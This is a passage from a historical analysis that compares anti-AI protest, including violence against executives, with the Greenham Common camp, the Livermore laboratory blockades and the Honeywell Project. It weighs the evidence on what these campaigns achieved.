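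Two cases are too few to show how much the rhetoric matters. If prosecutors are right about the document, Moreno-Gama was thinking about extinction when he went to Altman's house. But his lawyer says he was also psychotic, and nobody can know what he would have fixated on if PauseAI had not existed. Kirchner's colleagues described him as volatile and erratic. He also had grievances besides extinction, and said in an earlier press release that life would be "not worth living" if AI took over people's jobs and scientific discoveries.

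Far more people have heard the same message and done nothing violent. People can also turn to violence over AI without fearing extinction. Omni reports that in the same month as the attack on Altman's home, an unknown person fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note opposing data centres.

The evidence for the groups' reply is no better. A protest group cannot count the people who would have turned violent without a march to join, and Kirchner had led nonviolent protests for more than a year before he reportedly gave up on them. But the people around him noticed the change and told the police within days. City Journal argued that the anti-AI movement's ideas could give a moral excuse to a disaffected young man already fixated on violence, and that all he lacked was friends willing to look the other way. Members of a small group who know each other can notice such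 a person and refuse to look the other way, but PauseAI could hardly watch everyone on a public Discord server as closely.

### When the target is a person

Protesters often address their demands to a chief executive by name, because someone like Altman or Amodei can answer a letter or make a promise, and a person is easier to chant at than a corporation. But this also makes the danger from AI seem to depend on one person. For someone inclined to violence, it can turn a dispute about an industry into a personal grievance.

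That person's home is also usually easier to reach than a guarded office, and children may live there. After the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy. He suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker that week might have played a part. The profile could have affected the timing, but the Discord post about midnight came four months before it. The list of names and addresses that prosecutors describe would extend the same risk to other executives and investors, some of whom may never have spoken publicly about AI.

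Ordinary employees are also at risk, as OpenAI's advice about badges and logos showed. The hunger strikers most hoped to persuade these employees, but after a threat, fewer of them are likely to stop and talk to a stranger at the door, even a peaceful one.

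## Greenham Common, 1981 to 2000

The women's protest camp outside RAF Greenham Common, an airbase in Berkshire, England, lasted 19 years, compared with 30 days for Guido Reichstadter's fast outside Anthropic. The women arrived in September 1981 to stop the United States from putting nuclear missiles at the base. The missiles arrived in 1983, and the last of them left in 1991 under a treaty between the US and the Soviet Union. Campaigners often give the women some of the credit for that treaty, but this timeline makes the strongest versions of the claim hard to believe.

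### Why the missiles were coming

On 12 December 1979, ministers from every NATO country except France agreed in Brussels to put 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft (NATO, 1979). They were responding to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could hit Western Europe but not the American mainland. If the Soviet Union used it, the US could retaliate only with its long-range weapons, which might well bring a Soviet strike on American cities. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker explain in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* that European leaders doubted a president would take that risk. Missiles in Europe would let him retaliate without using the long-range weapons.

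The ministers also offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. The offer let NATO claim success whether it deployed the weapons or gave them up in a deal, which still complicates arguments about who deserves credit for the treaty.

Greenham was due to receive 96 of the cruise missiles, according to *Remembering Greenham Common* (Hudson, 2013). The base was a Royal Air Force station in name, but the US Air Force ran it.

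### From the march to the missiles' arrival

About 35 women, mostly Welsh, walked more than 100 miles from Cardiff and reached the base on 5 September 1981. They called themselves Women for Life on Earth and brought a letter for the base commander, according to Women's Legal Landmarks' *Women’s Peace Camp at Greenham Common*. Some chained themselves to the fence. Johnson (2023) recalls in *Date with history* that they wanted government ministers to discuss nuclear disarmament with them on television. The government could have agreed to that without giving up any missiles. Some of the marchers stayed after the guards taunted them to "stay as long as you want", writes Johnson, who later lived at the camp for five years.

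Men also stayed at the camp until February 1982, when the women who had got through the winter decided to make it women-only. They cited safety and practical reasons. The decision attracted women who wanted to end male domination as well as nuclear weapons, and it helped the campers to speak as mothers protecting their children. Some feminists disliked the project because they thought women had more urgent problems at home and at work.

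In March 1982, 250 women blockaded the base and police arrested 34 of them. Newbury District Council evicted the camp that September, but the women set up another nearby within days.

Embrace the Base, the protest that made Greenham famous, took place on 12 December 1982, the third anniversary of NATO's decision. Women linked arms around the entire base and hung family photographs on the fence. Hudson, who was there and later ran the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, puts the crowd at 30,000. Johnson gives more than 35,000, and Soper and Assiter, in *Greenham Common*, give "some 35,000". Most accounts give the fence's length as nine miles, so even the lowest figure is nearly two women per yard. The number who stayed to blockade the base the next day is less certain. Johnson remembers thousands sleeping there, while Soper and Assiter mention more than a thousand.

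On New Year's Day 1983, 44 women climbed the fence and danced on the half-built silos that would house the missiles. Police arrested all of them, and 36 went to prison. On 1 April, about 70,000 people formed a 14-mile human chain from Greenham to the nuclear weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield. In late October, women cut down about four miles of the fence after leading the police to expect a Halloween party.

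The campaign lost on its original demand when the first missiles arrived in November. The Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper, recalled that the government's supporters gloated over the women's failure, and that some campers went home dispirited while others came to replace them. On 11 December, in the largest women's protest at the base, about 50,000 women surrounded it, held up mirrors to it and pulled down long stretches of fence. Police made hundreds of arrests.

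### How the site helped the protesters

The base had a fence that the women could surround, decorate or cut. Newspaper readers could then see from a photograph how many women had come and what they wanted, without needing an explanation of nuclear strategy.

The ground around the base was common land, over which certain local people hold old rights such as grazing animals. Those rights did not entitle the women to live there, and from 1984 bailiffs tried to clear the camp almost every day. But the land was open, so the women could come back, and after an eviction in April 1984 many had returned by nightfall. They also set up smaller camps at the different gates, so clearing one did not end the protest.

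Pubs refused to serve the women living at the camp, vigilantes attacked them, and residents of Newbury formed a group called Ratepayers Against the Greenham Encampments.

Cruise missiles were also difficult to hide. In a crisis their crews would have driven them out of the base on huge launchers and dispersed into the countryside, so they had to practise on public roads. From 1984 Cruisewatch, a network of campers and local residents, followed the convoys. Supporters near the base raised the alarm by telephone chain, and protesters met the convoys on the road. Johnson describes photographs of launchers covered in pink porridge. Cruisewatch disrupted the exercises and showed that the missiles could not disappear in the way the military had intended. It would probably have done little in a real war, when soldiers would have cleared the roads by force.

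Anyone could tell whether the Greenham women had got what they wanted, because the missiles were either at the base or gone. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors from each side also checked that the other had destroyed the banned missiles. Protesters outside an AI company, by contrast, cannot see whether it has stopped training a model.

### The byelaws and the House of Lords

Simple trespass was not normally a crime in England, so at first the police had to use other charges against women who got into the base. They charged Johnson with breach of the peace for singing in a sentry box. In 1985 the Defence Secretary issued byelaws making it an offence to enter the fenced area without permission, and hundreds of women went to prison that spring.

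His power to do this came from the Military Lands Act 1892, which let him ban people from military land but did not let him interfere with rights of common. At Greenham and a neighbouring common, 62 people had such rights. They could take gravel and wood, and graze 90 animals between them. The byelaws made no exception for these people.

Newbury magistrates convicted two campers, Jean Hutchinson and Georgina Smith, of entering the base. Although neither woman claimed a right of common, they argued that the ban was invalid for everyone because the minister had no power to make one that broad. Reading Crown Court agreed and quashed the convictions in February 1988, but the Divisional Court restored them in October. Its judges concluded that if the minister had understood the limit on his powers, he would have exempted the commoners and still banned everyone else.

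The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the women's appeal in May 1990, with Hutchinson arguing her own case, and decided in their favour on 12 July. In *DPP v Hutchinson* (1990), Lord Bridge explained that a court can sometimes remove the unlawful part of a regulation and enforce the rest. Here, deleting words would not have fixed the regulation, so the court would have had to write in an exception itself. He accepted that courts may do even this if the regulation's purpose and effect stay essentially the same. In an earlier case, a ban on herring fishing had covered some waters outside the minister's power, but excluding them changed very little because they made up 0.8% of the area.

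Greenham was different because the byelaws were meant to keep every unauthorised person out of a military airbase. Rules that let 62 commoners and their animals wander through it would be "of a totally different character", so the court could not save the ban by adding an exception for them. Lord Bridge also doubted that anyone had left out protection for the commoners by accident, because five sets of byelaws for other military commons, made between 1976 and 1980, had all expressly protected commoners.

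Hutchinson and Smith won by showing that a minister had exceeded the powers Parliament gave him, and did not have to persuade any judge that nuclear missiles were dangerous. Wynd Kaufmyn's necessity defence required her to show that the danger she was protesting against was real and that she had no lawful way to prevent it. Protesters can challenge a government as Hutchinson and Smith did whenever it makes rules under an Act, but they cannot challenge a company that way for calling the police on them.

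But the victory came more than two years after the treaty was signed, and it did not settle what would happen to other women's sentences. When an MP asked whether the government would have those sentences reviewed or quashed, the Home Office minister John Patten promised only to consider what the women had to say, according to Hansard's *RAF Greenham Common (Sentences)*. The number affected is unclear. The Labour MP Dennis Skinner claimed in Hansard's *Military Land Act 1892* that the government had encouraged several thousand unlawful arrests, but his figure included Salisbury Plain as well as Greenham.

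After losing in court because of the common rights at Greenham, the government moved in 1991 to extinguish those rights over part of the land. A camp resident challenged this and failed, according to Estates Gazette's *Howse v Newbury District Council*. The 1892 power to make byelaws survived, and the Ministry of Defence used it again in 2007 for Aldermaston, according to the judgment in *Tabernacle v Secretary of State for Defence*.

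The women did less well when they challenged the missiles directly. With the Center for Constitutional Rights in New York and two members of Congress, they sued President Reagan in an American federal court. The first missiles reached Greenham before the judge ruled. In 1984 he dismissed the case as a political question for the elected branches of government.

### Did the camp help bring about the treaty?

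Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. These made up only 3 or 4% of the world's nuclear arsenal, and both countries could keep the warheads, but the treaty did remove the missiles that the women at Greenham had come to oppose.

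The best argument for the peace movement's influence starts six years earlier, on 18 November 1981, when Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the US would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The historian Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, shows that the American officials behind the proposal had mixed motives. Several said later that they had expected Moscow to refuse, which would give the US an excuse to deploy. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that people would suspect that motive.

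The offer was also a response to the marches. Reagan recalled that Europeans were "taking to the streets and protesting" when he decided to make it. On the evening of his speech, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor with a chuckle that the idea had come from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". If Wittner is right, the administration adopted the protesters' demand to weaken them, and was committed to it when a Soviet leader finally accepted.

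This is good evidence that protest shaped the offer, but most of the credit belongs to the wider European movement. The camp was only ten weeks old when Reagan spoke, and Embrace the Base was more than a year away. The Week's *The women of Greenham Common and their legacy 40 years on* quotes one of Reagan's advisers as saying that the zero option came "straight off the women's banners", but in Wittner's account Burt doesn't mention Greenham or women. The West German government had been pushing for a zero option too, so Washington could also have got the idea from there.

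Wittner also makes the much larger claim that modern nuclear disarmament measures have "resulted primarily" from citizens' campaigns. The marches may explain why Reagan made the offer in 1981, but not why Gorbachev accepted it in 1987.

Supporters of NATO's policy answer that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only once the West had some of its own to trade, so Moscow would have had less reason to disarm if the women had kept the missiles out in 1983. This is a serious objection to the camp's aim. Gorbachev's memoirs give it some support, since he wrote that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head". However, he was referring to the Pershing II, which was much faster than the missiles at Greenham and could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes.

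Some NATO leaders also deserve less credit than the argument implies. Margaret Thatcher publicly welcomed the zero option but had deep misgivings about it, because she wanted modern missiles in Europe whatever the Soviet Union did. She backed the final terms in May 1987, shortly before a general election, when Washington clearly favoured them. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, was even less enthusiastic.

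Gassert and colleagues put more weight on Reagan and Gorbachev, who signed the treaty. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons more than most of his advisers did, and by 1987 he badly needed a success after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. The Reykjavik summit in October 1986 had ended without agreement because Reagan would not compromise on his planned missile defence system. Within months, Soviet experts concluded that the system would not work in the foreseeable future, and Gorbachev forced his military to make concessions.

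These events explain the timing far better than the protests do, since the crowds at Greenham peaked in 1983. Bromley and Rosenberg, sympathetic critics on the left, pointed out in *After Exterminism* that the missiles would be removed only after the "effective political defeat" of anti-nuclear protest in every relevant European country. They added that the initiative had not come from the NATO governments the protesters had spent eight years trying to persuade.

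Gorbachev gave the women more credit. Johnson heard him tell a London meeting, many years later, that "Greenham women and the peace movement of Europe" had helped to achieve the treaty. The Week reports that, by his own account, the women influenced his decision to go to Reykjavik. Johnson is a good witness to what he said, but praise given long afterwards, with a veteran of the camp in the room, is weak evidence of what he was thinking in 1986.

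Public opinion affected the last stage of the negotiations. In 1987 the Soviet Union demanded that West Germany also give up 72 older Pershing missiles. Kohl resisted, then gave in to international pressure and to a German public that overwhelmingly opposed nuclear weapons. So the European peace movement probably helped get the zero option proposed, and made it hard for governments to refuse once Moscow accepted it. Greenham was one well-known part of that movement, but nobody has found a decision in Washington or Moscow that clearly depended on it.

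### Effects on opinion, parties and the women

The camp made cruise missiles famous in Britain, but its effect on votes is hard to find. Women from Greenham stood against Thatcher and her Defence Secretary, Michael Heseltine, in the June 1983 general election, and the Conservatives won by a landslide. Much of the press was hostile, comparing the camp to a witches' coven and asking why mothers who cared so much about their children were not at home with them.

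The Labour Party opposed the missiles and promised in that election to remove them. The women cannot have created Labour's policy of unilateral disarmament, because the party's conference voted for it in 1980, before the camp existed. They did not save the policy either, since Labour dropped it in 1989 after two more election defeats.

The effect on the participants is much easier to see. Johnson made a career in disarmament and worked on the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Sue Lent, who had marched from Cardiff with her one-year-old son, became deputy leader of the city's council. Other peace camps sprang up at the Faslane submarine base in Scotland and at NATO bases in America, Sicily, West Germany and the Netherlands. The Week quotes the film-maker Beeban Kidron as saying that the women "taught a generation how to protest". Participants who stayed in politics are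 the most likely to give interviews about the camp, so such accounts may flatter it. They also leave out some of what the protesters suffered. Hutchinson went to prison more than 15 times, and in 1989 a police vehicle killed a young protester, Helen Thomas, near the camp.

The US Air Force had left by 1992, but a few women stayed on to protest against Trident, Britain's own submarine-launched nuclear missiles. They also wanted a memorial on the site. Britain kept Trident, but the women won the right to build the memorial, and the last four then left in September 2000.

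## The Livermore weapons laboratory blockades

Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, about 40 miles east of Oakland in California, designed the warhead for the cruise missiles that went to Greenham Common. Protesters began blockading the laboratory in February 1982. Their two biggest blockades led to about 1,400 arrests that June and about 1,050 a year later. Most of those arrested in 1983 refused to leave jail until the authorities dropped a demand for two years' probation. The laboratory went on designing weapons, so this was the protesters' clearest victory.

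### A federal programme run by a university

The US government opened the laboratory in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, its older weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In the 1980s the government still owned the site and paid for the work, and the president and Congress decided which weapons to build. But the University of California ran the laboratory under a contract with the Department of Energy. The weapons designers were therefore university employees, and many lived in or near Livermore.

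Besides lobbying Washington, protesters could ask the scientists to resign or ask the regents, the university's governing board, to give up the contract. The regents had the power to do so, but the government could then have hired another contractor and kept most of the staff.

Campaigners had already appealed to the university's regents. *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records* (Ets-Hokin, 2022) lists papers from a 1979 regents' meeting and from a project to convert the university's weapons laboratories to other work. Activists founded the Livermore Action Group in Berkeley in October 1981 and turned to civil disobedience. The group's first goal was to halt the design, development and testing of all nuclear weapons, according to TriCollege Libraries' *Livermore Action Group Collected Records*.

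### The blockades of June 1982 and June 1983

The blockade on Monday 21 June 1982 was the group's fifth that year. *Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982) describes how the protesters prolonged it by going into the road in waves. When police had arrested one line of people, another formed further along, and officers had to walk over and start again, announcing the offence and photographing and handcuffing each person. Supporters called minglers added to the confusion by standing in the lines and slipping away before the arrests.

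Stallone, who edited a newspaper for the anti-nuclear movement, reported 1,332 arrests among about 4,000 protesters, and 89 more arrests the next day. Ets-Hokin gives 1,360 arrests and 7,000 demonstrators over the two days. The arrest figures are close enough to trust, but the crowd size is uncertain.

Jack Kahn, an assistant director of the laboratory, estimated that security on the Monday cost between $500,000 and $1 million. According to Stallone, the laboratory spent roughly that much on nuclear weapons development every working day. A blockade that size might therefore double the cost of a day's weapons work, but the protesters could not mount one every day.

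The blockaders returned on 20 June 1983, when about 1,000 officers were waiting. The police had closed the road to one of the four gates, so the blockaders blocked the other three and kept the officers busy for four hours. About 50 teenagers and younger children kept forming lines in the road. The police dragged them to the side for half an hour before realising they were moving the same children repeatedly, and then began arresting them. Stallone's second report, *LAG blockades Livermore Lab, sits in at jail* (1983), counts 980 adults and 72 juveniles arrested, out of 2,500 to 4,000 people who took part.

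### Affinity groups, consensus and training

By 1983 the Livermore Action Group had more than 2,000 activists in about 200 affinity groups, according to *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983* (Haber, 1983). An affinity group is a small group of people who protest together and look after each other. Some shared a religion or feminist politics, while others consisted of neighbours, parents or friends. Each group chose a representative, called a spoke, for a spokes council, which made the main decisions about a protest.

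The groups decided by consensus, so everyone had to agree before they acted. *Change Agent*, an essay critical of this style of politics, calls it "ultra-democratic" and says activist trainers taught it alongside the skills of nonviolent protest. Consensus is slow, and a few stubborn people can hold up hundreds. But people who have agreed to a plan are more likely to stick to it when it becomes unpleasant, which mattered in jail.

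In nonviolence training, some people usually played police officers or angry drivers while others practised keeping calm. Trainers also went through the likely charges and asked people to decide beforehand how far they would cooperate after an arrest. Much of this was in handbooks that activists revised for each campaign. The website *Direct Action Handbooks* traces the series back to a protest at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in about 1976. The 1982 Livermore handbook followed two for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

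### The jail stay of 1983

Prosecutors reduced the charges against the 1982 blockaders to jaywalking to save the county the cost of jury trials, and everyone was free by midnight on the Wednesday. Many protesters expected similarly light treatment in 1983, and planned to plead guilty or no contest, serve a short sentence and start organising the next protest.

The county held the 980 adults in circus tents at its Santa Rita jail and charged them with obstructing a thoroughfare. Joe Hurley, the deputy district attorney, had already dealt with more than a dozen blockades and wanted tougher sentences. He asked for two years' probation for everyone, plus 11 days in jail or a $250 fine.

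The blockaders objected mainly to the probation. Anyone who joined another blockade while on probation could go to jail for up to six months, so the sentence would have kept many of the group's most committed members away from protests until 1985. They also demanded equal sentences and a mass arraignment, in which they would all hear the charges and enter their pleas together. That would make it harder for the court to single anyone out.

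Judge John Lewis refused to arraign the blockaders together or discuss a deal. Their lawyers tried to have him removed for bias, partly because he belonged to the Valley Study Group, an invitation-only local club. Bill Perry, the laboratory's former head of public relations, described the club as the laboratory's main public relations effort in the area. Lewis stayed on the case, so the blockaders sat down in the tents and refused to go to court.

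He responded by requiring the full $1,000 bail instead of the usual 10% bond, and by threatening 45 days in jail for anyone who pleaded not guilty to get out at once and was later convicted. The higher bail requirement may well have helped the blockaders stay united, because anyone tired of the tents now needed ten times as much money to leave.

Most of them stayed. They held workshops and talent shows, and veterans of the Spanish Civil War told younger prisoners about earlier struggles. The men and women held separate Gay Day parades in costumes made from plates and rubbish. Each group had ten telephones, which they used to call each other and their supporters. On Saturday 25 June, 3,500 people demonstrated legally at the laboratory.

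Hurley gave way first and accepted the blockaders' counter-offer. Lewis and a second judge, named Hyde, agreed to drop the probation but insisted on a longer sentence or a larger fine.

| Terms | Jail or fine | Probation |
|---|---|---|
| Hurley's first demand | 11 days or $250 | Two years |
| The blockaders' counter-offer | 5 days or $150 | None |
| What the judges accepted | 8 days or $240 | None |

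The blockaders discussed the judges' terms in their affinity groups, sent representatives to a spokes council, and took its ideas back to their groups until everyone could accept the deal. Arraignments began on Friday 1 July, in batches of 50. Some people promised to pay the fine and left. Others chose more jail time and got out on 4 July, and a few pleaded not guilty because they hoped for a large political trial.

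The fine had fallen by only $10, and the people who stayed until 4 July spent 14 days in custody, three more than Hurley had first asked for. They accepted the extra time so that they could keep protesting afterwards. A blockader says in Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012) that probation would probably have severely damaged the local anti-nuclear movement. Within weeks of their release, activists were blockading a naval weapons station at Concord, also in the San Francisco Bay Area.

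### Why a few prisoners could not have done this

The tents cost the county $20,000 a day to rent, or about $220,000 by 1 July. If all 980 adults had paid the final fine, the money would barely have covered the rent. The county had this expense because the group was too big for the jail; ten prisoners would have fitted into the ordinary cells at almost no extra cost. The courts would also have lacked capacity if several hundred people had each asked for a jury trial.

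A prisoner who refuses arraignment alone loses her freedom, and the county can easily wait. Wynd Kaufmyn had just as little bargaining power in 2026. The Livermore prisoners' numbers protected them, but only if most of them held out. Anyone who accepted probation early would have saved the county money and weakened the others' position, which is why the affinity groups and slow meetings mattered so much.

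The same tactic had partly worked that March at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where police arrested more than 800 people during a week of protests against the MX missile. Prisoners refused to give personal details and partly protected others who faced harsher charges, according to FoundSF's *The Second Vandenberg Air Force Base Blockade, March 1983*.

A protest that depends on filling the jail can do little if the authorities send everyone home. At Concord that July, police released the first day's blockaders the same evening without charges, to save money and deny them publicity. When blockaders returned the next morning, police arrested about 60 and held only 25, most of them repeat offenders or people who had chained themselves to a gate. The court released those 25 that Thursday for time served.

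Blockading also requires people who can spend two weeks in jail. *It's About Times*, the newspaper Stallone edited, asked in its August–September 1983 issue whether civil disobedience was "a luxury that only a few can afford". Haber, one of the group's organisers, answered that relying on it shut out people with jobs and families. She reported that the June 1983 blockade had 20% fewer participants than the 1982 blockade, that members were still mostly white, and that 30 or 40 people did much of the organising. In September the group agreed to put more effort into legal demonstrations and community work.

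### Appeals to the scientists

A blockade at the gates forced the laboratory's employees to wait in their cars, facing people who thought their work was wrong. The activists hoped some employees would quit. The best-known employee who did was Perry, a publicist who had never designed a weapon. He quit on 17 May 1982, giving up a salary of $50,000 and a staff of 25.

Perry had spent the spring countering the protests. *Head of public relations quits* (*It's About Times*, 1982) reports that he promoted the message that employees opposed war as much as the demonstrators did, trained "bright, good-looking, articulate scientists" to give interviews, and set up a press room inside the fence, where reporters would hear less of the protest. After resigning, he compared the attitude of employees who were "just doing a job" to what former Nazis said at the Nuremberg trials.

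Perry left the laboratory three months after the first blockade, but he said "no cataclysmic event" had made him go, and he had worried about the morality of corporate work long before he joined. The blockades may have strengthened his doubts, because answering the protesters was a major part of his job. The newspaper also published a photograph of Karen Mewes, another former employee, who had left in 1980, before the blockades began, because she was afraid of radiation.

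Perry's message was effective because many scientists believed it. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who lived in Livermore in the late 1980s and interviewed weapons designers for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996), found that they had generally thought about the ethics of their work and concluded that nuclear weapons prevented war by deterring it. Telling them that nuclear war would be terrible would not make them resign. The protesters needed to persuade them that deterrence was likely to fail, or that the new weapons made it less stable, and a blockade could not do that. It could get them to discuss the issue with their families or colleagues, but there is no sign that enough of them resigned to delay a weapon.

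### The fasts of 1983 and 2007

On 6 August 1983, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, a small international group began the Fast for Life in Oakland, Paris and Bonn. They planned to live on water until the governments with nuclear weapons took a real step towards ending the arms race, a demand the University of California could not have met. They ended the fast after about 40 days, when some of them were dangerously weak. No government had taken the step they wanted.

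In May 2007, students from several University of California campuses fasted to ask the regents to end the university's role in running Livermore and Los Alamos. The regents had the power to agree and were due to meet that month. Students also had a recognised place in the university, so the strikers had an audience for their demand and a date when it could be decided. They stopped after about nine days, when the regents had met without agreeing.

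They had chosen an awkward moment, because the Department of Energy had just picked a new operator for Livermore, a company in which the university was a partner alongside the engineering firm Bechtel and others. The company took over that October. The regents could still have withdrawn, and by doing so they would have publicly declared that a famous university should not help make nuclear weapons. But the change of operator showed how easily the work could continue under different management. The university remains a partner in the company.

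A short fast by students was unlikely to sway the regents, who had resisted much stronger pressure from inside the university. In 1990, most faculty members who voted in a poll wanted to phase out the university's management of the laboratories, but the regents renewed the contracts.

### Effects outside the jail

The Livermore Action Group held no mass blockade in 1984 because it feared it would be a smaller copy of earlier ones, and the group dissolved in 1985. Smaller protests continued. Police arrested 37 people at the laboratory in April 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that police arrested 36 people in April 1987 who had blocked a gate after a religious service for 400 people. According to Kelley and Yundt's *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab* (2025), about 100 people gathered on 6 August 2025 for the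 80th anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and nine blocked an entrance.

Local opposition outlasted the group. Marylia Kelley, who co-wrote that account, helped found a residents' organisation in 1983 that still monitors the laboratory's weapons work and pollution. In 1986 Berkeley's voters made their city a nuclear-free zone, which restricted its dealings with companies that work on nuclear weapons. The blockades probably helped keep attention on nuclear weapons, but Berkeley already had many peace activists before the blockades began, so little of the credit for the vote belongs to them.

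The blockades' link with the nuclear freeze campaign is weaker than it looks. The campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Californians narrowly approved a freeze initiative in November 1982, five months after the largest blockade. The campaign's organisers were trying to win over conservatives as well as radicals. Alan George, one of the organisers, wrote to *It's About Times* that the campaign had kept to a single issue and avoided polarising ones. The newspaper replied that this risked uniting everyone "for nearly nothing". The blockades may have drawn attention to the initiative or put cautious voters off, and the result alone cannot show which effect was stronger.

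Winning support for a freeze also did little to stop the weapons. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, then authorised $2.6 billion to buy 27 MX missiles, whose warhead was designed at Livermore.

Waging Nonviolence makes the larger claim that global resistance in those years "created the conditions" for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and that Livermore played a modest part. The US carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, seven years after the Livermore Action Group dissolved. By then a mass movement in Kazakhstan had helped close the main Soviet test site, Moscow had stopped testing, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Congress then voted for a moratorium. American protest may have helped keep Congress interested in a ban, but the demonstrations at the Nevada test site, one of which led to 438 arrests in February 1987, were more directly about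 testing than the Livermore blockades were.

Weapons work at Livermore continued after test explosions stopped. The government paid the laboratory to replace the explosions with supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments, and its scientists went on to work on new and refurbished warheads. The US signed the test ban treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and it is still not in force. Of the three things the Livermore Action Group first wanted to halt, only test explosions have stopped.

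Handbooks provide the best evidence of the blockades' influence on how later activists organised. *Direct Action Handbooks* lists a 1986 edition for the Pledge of Resistance, a campaign against US wars in Central America that grew out of the Livermore and Vandenberg protests. A later manual, *Handbook for NonViolent Action*, draws on the group's 1983 handbook and has its own chapters on affinity groups, consensus and jail solidarity. Fifth Estate's *Direct Action*, a review of the novel of the same name, describes blockades like those at Livermore as forerunners of the one that disrupted the World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle in 1999. The review should not count as independent support, because this passage closely follows the novel's foreword by Starhawk, an activist from the same movement.

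The historian Barbara Epstein, who was in jail with the blockaders, treats this way of organising as one of the movement's main purposes in *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991). According to her publisher, the University of California Press, she argues that the movement wanted a whole society based on equality and nonviolence, and that it is best understood from the inside. By that standard, the meetings in the tents were themselves an achievement. They also changed some participants. One young man told the judge that he had joined the blockade "as a lark", but that two weeks of workshops in jail had made him an anti-nuclear activist.

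Haber feared that belonging to the group could become "the end to which all other ends are subordinated", and that its members would grow close without making progress toward stopping a weapon.

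## Protests against companies that made nuclear weapons

Governments owned the base at Greenham and the laboratory at Livermore, but the US government bought most of its missiles and many of their parts from private companies. Some of these companies also sold consumer goods, such as Honeywell's thermostats and General Electric's (GE's) light bulbs, so protesters could appeal to their customers and shareholders as well as to politicians. Activists in Minneapolis campaigned against Honeywell from 1968, and a national boycott of GE began in 1986. Honeywell gave up most of its weapons business in 1990, and GE sold its aerospace division in 1993. Campaigners claimed both as victories, but other companies took over the work because the government still wanted the weapons.

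### The Honeywell Project

Marv Davidov, who had taken part in the Freedom Rides against segregation, founded the Honeywell Project in December 1968. Opponents of the Vietnam War had begun to look for weapons makers near home, and the Minneapolis group found that Honeywell was the largest in Minnesota, according to Waging Nonviolence's *A 40-year fight against cluster bombs offers lessons* (2025). Honeywell's most notorious product was the cluster bomb, which opens in mid-air and scatters hundreds of smaller bombs. By the 1980s the protesters were also objecting to the parts Honeywell made for nuclear weapons.

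The group wanted Honeywell to stop making weapons and convert its factories to civilian work without cutting jobs. According to St. Louis Park Historical Society's *The Honeywell Project*, which relies largely on Davidov's own account, he took this plan to the chairman, James Binger, in 1969 and offered to bring in people to help, but without success. An early Honeywell Project document lists war production as 26% of the company's sales and 40% of its profits in 1970. If those figures are right, the plan would have required Honeywell to give up some of its most profitable work. The demand was still sensible, since Honeywell already sold civilian products, and it gave activists something to offer the workers they leafleted at the factory gates.

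Honeywell also had to hold an annual meeting, where shareholders could challenge the board. In April 1970 about 3,000 people marched to its headquarters while sympathetic shareholders prepared to force a vote on its military contracts. Some of the crowd broke windows and pushed their way in. Binger closed the meeting after 14 minutes, before anyone could vote. Activists suspected that FBI informants had encouraged the violence. A lawsuit over surveillance of the group ended in a $70,000 settlement in 1985, long after the original campaign had faded with the end of the Vietnam War.

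### Mass arrests at the headquarters

Davidov revived the group in 1981 after hearing a talk by Carl Kabat, a priest who had helped damage missile parts at a GE plant the year before. Months of vigils achieved nothing. On 4 November 1982, protesters padlocked and barricaded the headquarters doors, and police eventually arrested 36 of them. Thirty stood trial the following February and argued that Honeywell was guilty of war crimes. The prosecutor told the jury that the case was only about trespass, and the jury convicted them after two hours. Crisis Magazine's *Contempt of Court*, a hostile commentary, reports the sentence as a $100 fine or 20 hours of community service. By comparison, Wynd Kaufmyn got 14 days in jail for a similar blockade of OpenAI.

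Police arrested 151 people at the next blockade, in April 1983, by the historical society's count, or 139 according to the Star Tribune's *Tony Bouza, colorful and controversial Minneapolis police chief in the 1980s*. The arrest of Erica Bouza, the police chief's wife, brought the campaign much more publicity. On 24 October thousands of people blocked the entrances for about 12 hours, and police arrested 577. Protesters across the country demonstrated the same day against the missiles bound for Greenham and other European bases. The University Daily Kansan's *1,500 people join protest across U.S* (1983), a news agency report, cites a pamphlet that listed Honeywell's work on the Trident, cruise and MX missiles.

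Bouza was among those arrested again in October. The La Crosse Tribune (1983) reported that she and six other women had broken their probation from April, and that she would serve ten days. The Livermore prisoners had stayed in jail that summer to avoid this kind of probation.

Larry Dunham, a member of the group, told Waging Nonviolence that one aim was to overload the courts with cases. The same article claims 67 acquittals in 85 criminal trials, which seems high because other accounts of the campaign mention only a few acquittals. Davidov counted about 2,200 arrests between 1982 and 1989.

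The blockades shrank as they became routine. Arrests fell from 577 in October 1983 to 284 the following April, 135 in May 1985 and 48 that November. In April 1986 a radio reporter described the protest as the usual annual demonstration, with no surprises and buses ready to take people away, according to the archive summary of MPR's *Honeywell protestors arrested during annual demonstration* (1986).

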